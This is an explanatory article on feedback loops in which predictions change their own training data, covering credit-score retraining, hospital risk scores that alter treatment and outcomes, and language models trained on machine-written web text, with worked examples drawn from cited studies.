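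Later work has tried to make retraining steadier or more accurate. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) trains on data from several earlier rounds instead of only the latest. In a credit simulation, this reduced the swings and reached roughly the same stable point, but the loss was sometimes higher along the way. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts an approval threshold in steps to control an error rate while applicants respond to each new threshold. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) includes the expected response in the training objective. On credit data with simulated responses, this was about as accurate as ordinary training when the responses were weak and more accurate when they were strong.

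Some changes, such as paying off other debts, may also lower the real risk of default. Chien and colleagues therefore considered telling rejected applicants which changes would get them approved, and assumed that everyone followed the advice. In the basic simulation, this raised the censored group's approval rate from zero to 42%, or to 53% when combined with random approvals. Applicants' net improvement was about 22% when the features affected repayment and about 3% when they affected only the score. A lender should therefore advise applicants to change only features that it has good reason to think affect repayment.

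### Stable but harmful

Suppose a lender charges a low interest rate if a group's score is below 10% and a high rate otherwise. At the low rate 8% of the group default, and at the high rate 14% do. A score of 8% leads to the low rate and 8% defaults, so it is stable. But a score of 14% leads to the high rate and 14% defaults, so it is stable too. Both scores are perfectly accurate, and retraining changes neither. A lender that starts with the higher score will see six unnecessary defaults for every 100 borrowers and will have no evidence that anything is wrong. (Accurate predictions can do similar harm in medicine.)

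This example does not meet the convergence condition, because a tiny change in the score near 10% changes the default rate by six points. But a single stable point can also be harmful. In the example with two groups, 75% of the riskier group defaults at the stable point. If the lender gave these borrowers the terms it offers someone with a score of zero, 60% would default. Retraining finds scores that match the defaults they help cause, but does not compare this outcome with the outcomes under other interest rates.

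A lender's interests may also differ from its borrowers', because it may earn more from the higher interest payments than it loses to the extra defaults. Fybish and Susnjak warn that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them toward outcomes more profitable for the firm. A stable point is good enough if the lender only needs accurate forecasts under its current policy, but to judge the policy itself, the lender needs to know what borrowers would do at a different rate.

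### Separating the score's effect from the borrower's risk

Past records often cannot answer this question. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyze a graph in which the features affect repayment both directly and through the score:

features → score → repayment

features → repayment

The goal is to estimate E[repayment | features, do(score = s)], the average repayment among applicants with given features if the lender assigned them a score of s. This is difficult because most models always give the same score to the same features, so the records contain no two applicants with the same features but different scores.

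For example, suppose the only feature x is the share of income that an applicant spends on debt, and the score is 0.5x. The true probability of default is 0.2x + 0.4 × score, so the lender observes a default rate of 0.4x. The lender would observe the same rate if the score had no effect and the probability were simply 0.4x, or if the probability depended only on the score and were 0.8 × score. More data from the old model would not show which formula is right, because all three give the same result when the score is 0.5x. For someone with x = 0.5 and a score of 0.25, they all predict a 20% chance of default. If a new model gave this person a score of 0.125, the true probability would be 15%, but the formula with no score effect would predict 20% and the formula with only the score would predict 10%.

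Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which past data can separate the effects:

- **The score contains randomness.** The lender can then compare similar applicants, as in Google's method for detecting feedback, but only for scores that the noise could have produced. Some companies already add noise to predictions to protect privacy.
- **The score depends on the features in a more complicated way than repayment does.** If the direct effect of debt is a straight line but the score also contains x², any x² pattern in defaults must come from the score. The analyst has to assume that the direct effect really is that simple.
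- **The score has only a few levels.** Suppose applicants just below a cutoff pay a low rate and default 9% of the time, while those just above it pay a high rate and default 12% of the time. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, so the higher level causes about three points of defaults. Applying this figure to people far from the cutoff requires the further assumption that the score has the same effect on everyone.

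Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census data with simulated effects. When the score was a fixed linear function of the features, including it as an input made predictions for a new model less accurate than leaving it out. Under each of the three conditions, including it made predictions about as accurate as training on data from the new model would have. A little noise in the score was enough to achieve this. The lender must have stored each score to use this approach. They also recommend changing models gradually, because estimates become less reliable for scores far from past ones.

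The graph assumes that the score does not change applicants' features and that one borrower's score does not affect another's repayment. It therefore does not cover the strategic applicants in the credit simulation.

Randomly assigning scores would be the most reliable method, but according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, regulation currently prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random. Where an experiment is possible, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people it needs. If the default rates under two predictions are a and b, the minimum size of each group is about

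n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

An experiment with about 336 people in each group would detect a difference between 10% and 15% only about half the time. Detecting a difference between 10% and 11% equally often would take about 7,200 people in each group. A lender would want larger groups than these, so a small lender may be unable to tell a weak effect from none.

Existing customers may also be a poor guide to new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which predictions affect the people in the training data and the wider population differently. In the worst case, current borrowers behave as the model predicts while future applicants do the opposite. The paper proves that the more a model changes people's behavior, the less one can learn about the population from its data.

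### What a loan officer changes

On the path through approvals, an officer can add repayment records by approving people the model would reject. But the officer picks these people for a reason, so they do not represent everyone the model rejects. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an officer who rejects an applicant because of a court judgment that is not in the model's data. Repayments are then missing for a reason the records do not contain, so weighting by the recorded features cannot fully correct for the gap. Recording the reason for each override is the remedy. An officer also cannot supply the missing label by judging whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because that judgment is another prediction.

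*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officers to learn about applicants whom some officers reject. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to two officers at random. The strict one approves 50% of applicants, of whom 5% default, and the lenient one approves 70%, of whom 10% default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the additional 20% of applicants have a default rate of (0.70 × 10% − 0.50 × 5%) / 0.20 = 22.5%. The comparison gives no information about the 30% whom both would reject. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree, which is risky if the officers all share the same prejudice.

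A randomized trial can also show whether a model helps officers, and D'Amour explains why the missing repayments matter less in this case. Suppose officers without the model approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 repay, while officers with the model approve 650 of another 1,000 and 590 repay. Random assignment makes the number of applicants who would repay about the same in both groups. The officers with the model therefore rejected about 50 fewer applicants who would have repaid, although nobody knows how many such applicants they still rejected. The trial can't give an equally exact answer for a model that decides alone. If the model would approve 100 people whom officers rejected, anywhere from none to all of them might default.

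An officer can weaken the self-fulfilling effect of the interest rate by offering a lower rate to someone with a high risk score. The lender then has to store the rate as well as the score. Otherwise the next model may link the repayment to the borrower's features alone and underestimate the risk for similar people who pay the full rate. An officer who checks documents can catch applicants who misreport their income, but not those who actually closed a credit line just to improve their score. An officer who approves the training data before each release will see who defaulted, but not which of them would have repaid at a lower rate.

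## Hospital risk scores: warnings that change the outcome they predict

A clinical risk score estimates the probability that a patient will suffer a harm such as a heart attack, kidney injury or death. If a warning leads to effective treatment, the harm often does not happen. The patient's record then combines worrying test results with a good outcome, and a new score trained on such records will underestimate the danger. A bad forecast can also lead clinicians to withhold a treatment that would have helped, in which case the forecast comes true and looks accurate.

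### A second path from the patient to the outcome

The unrolled graph is:

patient's state → score 1 → treatment → outcome → record → score 2 → …

The patient's state also has a direct arrow to the outcome and, because clinicians examine the patient, one to the treatment. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that using a score opens a second path from the patient's features to the outcome. Score 1 estimates P(outcome | features). Its successor, score 2, estimates P(outcome | features, do(compute and share score 1)). Score 2 is correct while score 1 stays in use, but the hospital replaces score 1 with score 2, which removes the warnings that made the outcome rare.

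Suppose 1,000 patients a year have test results that lead to a serious infection in 30% of cases. Clinicians give a preventive drug to anyone with a score above 20%, and the drug reduces the risk to 10%. If the hospital retrains the score each year on the previous year's patients, this happens:

| Version | Predicted risk | Do clinicians give the drug? | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
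| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |

Every second version causes 200 avoidable infections.

The same bias can affect a single input. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission. A score reflects this risk, and doctors take patients off the drug. If the next score is trained on the prescriptions recorded before the doctors acted and the admissions recorded afterwards, it will underestimate the drug's danger.

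Retraining in this way is harmless if hospitals use a score only to inform patients about their prospects, because the graph then has no arrow from the score to the treatment. Hospitals also have good reasons to update scores. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one hospital shut down a sepsis model because its patients had become too different from those in the training data.

### Settling or swinging

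Clinicians usually respond to a higher score with more treatment, which lowers the risk. Liley and colleagues prove that under this assumption each type of patient has exactly one stable score. Repeated retraining either converges to that score, alternately overshooting and undershooting it, or ends up alternating between two other values. As in lending, retraining converges if the score's influence on the outcome is weak enough.

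A stable score can still be a bad guide to treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If the amount of treatment is proportional to the score, the score might settle at 30%. This would happen, for example, if the share of such patients who got the treatment equaled the score divided by 0.6. Successive versions of the score would predict 50%, 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, approaching 30%. The stable score is accurate, but only half of these patients get a treatment that all of them need. If clinicians reacted twice as strongly, the predictions would instead alternate between 10% and 37% forever.

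A better first score can also lead to a worse second one. The more accurately a score directs treatment, the more it changes the outcomes and the more misleading the new records become. Liley and colleagues warn that a hospital may then reject a better training method because its scores appear to perform worse.

Their preprint also considers keeping every old score in use and adding each new one. Clinicians treat the patient according to the first score, then again according to the second, which estimates the risk that remains. This means clinicians use the new score in the situation it was trained on. In a simplified case, this gradually brings everyone to about the same risk, but in other cases the scores behave chaotically. This approach also requires treatments that clinicians can repeat or intensify for each new score.

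### Simulations with intensive-care records

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of the effects of prevention, based on data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. One model predicted death after admission to intensive care, with a threshold chosen to flag 90% of the patients who would die. The researchers divided the records into ten periods. After each period, they changed some correctly flagged deaths to survivals, to represent deaths clinicians had prevented, and retrained the model.

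Even when clinicians prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining reduced the model's specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly does not flag, from 0.44 to 0.27. For 900 survivors, this means 657 false alarms instead of 504. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher score than a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half.)

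Results varied a lot between periods, so the averages over all rounds are more informative. Average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when clinicians prevented 5% of these deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented half. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly considered safe died from neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, neglect changes about four labels, roughly as many as prevention does at the 5% rate, so the losses at that rate may not come from prevention alone.

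Feedback can also pass from one model to another. In a second scenario, clinicians used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. The researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. If clinicians using the kidney model had prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of these patients would have survived. With these outcomes changed, the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63, although no earlier version of it had been in use.

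In a third scenario, clinicians used several models at once, and acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other predictions outdated. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which reports figures from the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9–39% in the first scenario and 8–15% in the second. In the third, two models reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

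*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated self-fulfilling predictions. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, clinicians may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the illness, and the patient then dies. The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. When the model wrongly predicted a death, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death with a probability that represented clinicians' trust in the model. They assumed that a wrong prediction of survival does not change the outcome, because the patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

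Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model also flags 20% (180) of the other 900. With full trust in the model, the next training set contains 280 deaths. With 50% trust, it contains 190. The next model learns that patients with milder symptoms die, so it flags more of them.

With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model flags) grew with each update, even though the researchers reset the threshold every time to aim for 20%. In one test the AUC still stayed stable, because the predicted risks rose with little change in how the model ranked patients. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year with feedback, but worse than one updated every year on clean data. Training only on recent data, which is often good advice when hospitals change, was among the worst ways to update. Keeping the original training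 data slowed the growth in errors.

Adam and colleagues modeled clinicians' trust in two ways. Constant trust of 50–90% slowed the growth compared with full trust. Conditional trust was 1 minus the model's previous false positive rate, so clinicians relied less on a model that produced more false alarms. This helped with one type of model but not with another. The second type's threshold rose, which reduced false alarms on the old data used to measure its errors, so clinicians trusted it more while its new training data were still wrong.

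The best remedy was to drop every patient the model had flagged from the new training data. This worked almost as well as an ideal method that removed only the wrong labels. Randomly dropping the excess deaths was nearly as effective as dropping all flagged patients, while dropping the flagged patients with the lowest predicted risk did worse. Dropping all flagged patients suits this simulation because only they could have wrong labels, and it improved the AUC on these data even without feedback. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, removing patients whose predictions clinicians had acted on did not restore specificity.

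Both studies used real patients' records but assumed how often a prediction changed an outcome. They are good evidence that small changes in the labels can harm a model, but the size of the effect in a real hospital depends on how clinicians respond. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis.

### Scores that harm patients while staying accurate

A risk score can do harm before anyone retrains the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those a model predicts will survive for six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better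 to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

For example, suppose there are 100 patients of each type and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors:

| | Slow-growing: survive | Fast-growing: survive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumors treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The new policy withdraws a helpful treatment from only the group with the worse outlook, which makes that group's outcomes even worse. The wider gap between the groups makes survivors easier to tell apart from non-survivors, so the AUC rises. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would consider the model a success, even though twenty more patients die.

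A helpful score can look like a failure for the same reason. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks, and a new score leads doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. The score prevents 15 heart attacks, but its AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Whether a change in the AUC is good news depends on the earlier policy and on whom the hospital now treats:

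| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a score based on a single yes-or-no feature, at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In numerical experiments, harmful scores sometimes raised their own AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Real policies are more complicated, so the table is a warning about relying on the AUC and not a test that hospitals can use for every score.

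They also prove a result about calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 30% have the outcome. If a score is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the outcomes in each group must be the same as before. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change made no difference. Such a score has not improved any decisions. In the radiotherapy example, the original model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumors, so it is no longer calibrated once only 30% survive. Retraining would restore calibration by changing the prediction to 30%, and the hospital would continue to withhold the treatment. (With more features, benefits and harms among patients with the same score could cancel out.)

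The best test of a score is therefore whether patients do better when clinicians use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the score to randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the score gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed too.

### Why clinical judgment does not remove the cycle

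Even when a clinician decides on every treatment, that decision is part of the path from the score to the outcome unless the clinician ignores the score. Clinicians who are skeptical of false alarms can slow the cycle, as they did in Adam and colleagues' simulation. But when a warning is correct, a clinician with good judgment treats the patient effectively, which changes the label.

The score influences treatment, so the outcome is not a blind label even if the doctor who records it has never seen the score. Some outcomes are also decisions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom a model previously rated at high risk of readmission.

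Clinicians' judgment also affects the data before any score exists. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors may have given aspirin to some women in the original training data because the women seemed at risk, which would have made their features look safer. Judgment can also influence a score's inputs, for instance when a worried doctor orders an unusual test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises hospitals to check whether a model's accuracy depends on such inputs, because these inputs may not yet exist when the model is most needed.

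### Recording the treatment and modeling its effect

To adjust for the score's effect, a hospital can record which patients clinicians treated and estimate what would have happened to them without treatment. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* emphasizes the need to track patients affected by predictions. But in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, adding a variable for whether clinicians had acted on a prediction did not fully correct the retrained models, and at high rates of prevention it made no noticeable difference to the new model for predicting deaths.

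Clinicians often choose treatments for reasons that are not in the record. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same test results and an average untreated risk of 30%. Half look frail and have a risk of 40%, and the other half look well and have a risk of 20%. Clinicians treat the frail ones. If the record does not mention frailty, a model trained on the untreated patients will estimate a risk of 20% for all 1,000. Patients who received a score but no treatment therefore cannot replace a random holdout.

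Even with complete records, adjustment works only if some patients similar to the treated ones went untreated. This is less likely when a score is accurate, because clinicians then follow it more consistently. If they treat every patient with a score above 20%, the records contain no untreated patients in that range.

Liley and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead fix how each score leads to treatment. It would then know how clinicians had changed each patient's condition and could train the model on the condition after treatment. This is difficult if treatment also affects things nobody measures, and the fixed procedure might be subject to medical device regulation.

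### Monitoring a score that changes treatment

The same bias affects monitoring, which hospitals need to detect when a score becomes unreliable. Feng and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Clinicians can respond with a follow-up appointment after five days. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would return without a follow-up, and appointments prevent half of these readmissions. The hospital then records 20 readmissions, so the model seems to have exaggerated the risk even though it was right about the risk without a follow-up.

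The study compared three standards that a hospital could monitor:

- **Average accuracy** requires that enough of the model's positive and negative predictions turn out to be correct overall.
- **Accuracy in subgroups** requires the same within each chosen group of patients.
- **No overconfidence** requires that predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks in any group.

For each standard, the hospital can use ordinary records or randomly assign follow-ups. If it uses ordinary records for the first two standards, it needs an initial phase to learn how clinicians choose treatments, and then gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. The third standard does not need these weights because it compares each outcome with the risk the model predicted for the treatment the patient received.

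All the methods keep a running total of errors and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. For the third standard, suppose the model predicts a 20% risk and the hospital tolerates an error of 5 percentage points. Each readmission adds 0.75 to the total, and each patient who is not readmitted subtracts 0.25. The total falls by an average of 0.05 per patient if the true risk is 20%, but rises by an average of 0.15 per patient if the true risk rises to 40%.

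Feng and colleagues simulated 12 situations in which patients' risk suddenly increased. A method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for everyone, partly because using the model had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy, but it was sometimes among the slowest when risk rose only for some patients. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, checking for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the problem. Randomizing follow-ups slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-ups, but sped it up when the change affected patients who received them, because clinicians otherwise scheduled few.

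They conclude that using ordinary records to check this model for overconfidence would be reasonable. The check still assumes the records include every important reason for the clinicians' choices. It also tests only whether the predictions are correct for a given treatment. The radiotherapy model could pass by correctly predicting survival with and without treatment, even while the hospital's policy continued to harm patients.

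### Holdouts and how large they should be

A hospital that uses a random holdout does not need to model clinicians' choices. In the pre-eclampsia example, doctors would not calculate a score for women in the holdout and would decide about aspirin as they did before the score existed. A new score fitted to data from these women would estimate the risk under usual care, which may include some treatment.

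The holdout must be large enough to train a good score, but its patients do not benefit from the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients and n is the size of the holdout. The average cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. Suppose 10% of patients have a complication without a score, and 6% + 4/n do with one (so 10% if n = 100). For 10,000 patients:

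| Size of holdout | Complications in holdout | Complications among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| 500 | 50 | 646 | 696 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 576 | 676 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 496 | 696 |

The best hold-out size is 1,000, or 10% of patients. With 40,000 patients it would be 2,000, or 5%. But a hospital with 400 patients would have to hold out half of them, and the score would reduce its complications only from 40 to 36. Small hospitals would therefore need to share data. In practice, k₂(n) is hard to estimate because it depends on how much harm a less accurate score would do.

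Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that holdouts are better than the alternatives in large populations if risks change over time and more accurate scores prevent more harm. They measure how much more harm occurs than if the hospital knew every patient's risk exactly. With suitable holdouts and more frequent updates, this extra harm grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients suffer four times as much extra harm in total. If the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whose treatment it influenced, the extra harm grows at least in proportion to N.

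The score can also affect holdout patients. Clinicians who use it every day may learn which kinds of patients it flags and apply this knowledge to patients without a score. The graph then has a path from the score through the clinicians' experience to the holdout patients. Assigning some clinicians only to holdout patients would reduce this effect, as long as they had not already learned the score's patterns.

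### When withholding a warning is unacceptable

The main objection to holdouts is that they deny some patients a useful warning to improve the care of others. In the example with 10,000 patients, the 1,000 in the holdout have 100 complications, but would have about 64 if clinicians used the score. Adam and colleagues also argue that clinics would reject random variation in a model's decisions, because clinicians would lose trust if two similar patients got different predictions. A holdout avoids this problem by showing no prediction, but it still treats similar patients differently.

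The argument for holdouts is that the alternatives also harm patients. An outdated or biased score affects everyone, whereas a holdout limits the loss to a known group. The case is strongest when no trial has shown that the score helps. The holdout patients may then lose nothing, and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's tests whether the score is useful. A holdout is also easier to justify for conditions that are not life-threatening and that doctors usually recognize without a score, such as tooth decay.

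Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a hospital cannot use a holdout if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. This would apply to a warning known to prevent deaths that clinicians would not prevent without it. Their formula represents this case as an infinite k₁. The hospital must then accept a less accurate score in the long run, or rely on assumptions about how clinicians choose treatments.

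*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate a risk score and the treatment it triggers without withholding the score from anyone. It compares patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below. Updates to the model or threshold complicate this comparison, because they depend on earlier patients' outcomes and affect later patients' treatment. The method accounts for the risk that each version of the model would have assigned to each patient, and it relies on updates being rare or gradual. The results may not apply to patients far from the threshold.

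## Language models trained on text that models wrote

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. People use the model to write, and some of that writing ends up on web pages that developers collect to train later models. In experiments, models trained only on model-written text get worse with each generation, but adding that text to human-written text does much less damage. In a second causal path, people write about AI, and training on that writing can change how later models behave.

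### From one developer's model to another's training set

The unrolled graph is:

model 1 → text 1 → published pages 1 → training set 2 → model 2 → text 2 → …

In every round, arrows also run from human writers and other developers' models to the published pages. Any developer who collects those pages trains on text from all of these sources.

Training language models on a fixed human-written corpus creates no feedback loop. If a developer trains every version on the same books, all printed before 2000, the causal graph has an arrow from the books to each model but none from any model to the books, so a bad version cannot make the next one worse. If the developer adds last year's web pages, the training set depends on what models wrote last year.

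Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analyze such connections between developers. Model collapse is a loss of quality in models that train on the output of earlier models. In their graph, an arrow runs from each model to every model that learns from its output, and human data sources have no incoming arrows. One of their examples includes these four models:

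- **Model A** learns only from its own output.
- **Model B** learns from A and from a stable source, which never changes.
- **Model C** learns only from stable sources.
- **Model D** learns only from C.

A and B collapse, while C and D do not, even though D learns only from another model. B collapses although it has access to good data, because A has no path from a stable source. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a broader class of statistical models. Language models are more complicated, but the result shows how one developer's feedback cycle could harm another's model.

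### How much of the web is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and corrects for the errors of two detectors. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the best-connected sites, so collecting only from the best-connected sites would reduce the share but not eliminate it.

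*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The study used one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues but did not correct for its errors. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

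Machine-written text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the company Graphite found that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. Even if the share among new pages stays constant, the share across the whole web can keep rising, because newer pages make up more of the web each year.

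Detectors are better at estimating such totals than at judging single pages. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's study by Bestvater and colleagues, two versions of the detector Pangram agreed on 96% of pages, but two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree on about 90%. The open version also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which were probably human-written. Another detector, Binoculars, identified only 15% of the machine-written text in a test in languages other than English.

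### How models forget rare things

The best-known evidence of harm from this cycle is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Models trained on text that earlier models wrote lose information mainly because every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If the successor learns only from these sentences, it cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. The loss can be worse if a model is too simple to represent the data or if training fails to find the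 best fit.

The same process occurs with a normal distribution, which is defined by its mean and standard deviation. Suppose the mean starts at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. Each round draws 100 values from the current distribution and estimates both numbers from them, and the estimates define the distribution for the next round. In a typical run, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 500. The mean is typically off by about 1 after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

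They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the real articles. It then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and so on. They ran this chain five times.

The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. When each generation trained only on the previous one's text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a mostly sensible text about architecture, but the ninth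 generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Penalizing repetition led the models to choose less suitable words, and later generations did even worse.

The experiment shows that repeated training on model output can damage a language model. But no developer trains a new model only on its predecessor's output.

### Adding to the human data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if synthetic data (data that a model generated) accumulate alongside the original data. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When this replaced the earlier data, prediction error rose with each generation. When the researchers added it to all the earlier data, the error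 stayed the same or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they served as the fixed original.)

Accumulated datasets are larger, which could have explained the improvement, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with equally large, entirely synthetic datasets. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data must have contributed to the improvement. When other kinds of data accumulated, error stayed roughly constant for a model of molecule shapes but rose slowly for a model of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared.

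They also proved a result for linear regression. Suppose each round adds T data points with d input variables and random noise of variance σ². After n rounds, the expected error is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its original size if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. When data accumulate, the nth round supplies only 1/n of them, so its noise moves the fitted model by 1/n as much, and squaring this gives the 1/n² in the second sum.

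In the Gaussian example, if the standard deviation stays at 1, accumulating the data keeps the typical error of the mean below 0.13, compared with about 1 after 100 rounds of replacement. The path from each model to the next training set remains, but the original data also have an arrow to every model, which is enough to keep the error from growing without limit.

### What researchers still disagree about

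Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. They found eight definitions in 28 papers. For example, one image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. Some researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while others disagreed because the error had a limit. Similarly, in the Gaussian theorem, the expected distance grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because rare values disappear.

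Schaeffer and colleagues predict that models trained on the web will not fail catastrophically, because developers keep their old human-written data, collect more and filter it better. They expect models to lose some rare information, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. The loss could particularly affect minority groups, whose language and circumstances appear less often in the data.

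*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a different comparison. In its regression setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This is compatible with an upper limit on the error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula, the error after ten rounds of accumulation is 1.55 times the original. If all ten rounds had supplied human data, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the original, as long as T is much larger than d. The model is still useful, but the synthetic data do not replace the human data that the developer could have collected.

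Researchers agree more about the extremes than about how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable if training uses only synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data can prevent it, but that small, fixed proportions seem insufficient. The amount needed is still unknown and probably depends on how developers select synthetic text and on whether they care about average performance or rare cases.

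### Finding the harmful path in test-time training

In these experiments, each model learned from synthetic text and also wrote the text for the next round. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, separated these two things by changing one dependency at a time. Test-time training means that some of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, continue to change while people use it. This can help the model remember a long document. But if it learns from its own output, the feedback cycle can run many times within a single session:

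weights 1 → text 1 → weights 2 → text 2 → …

The text also affects later predictions without changing the weights, because the model can still read its recent text.

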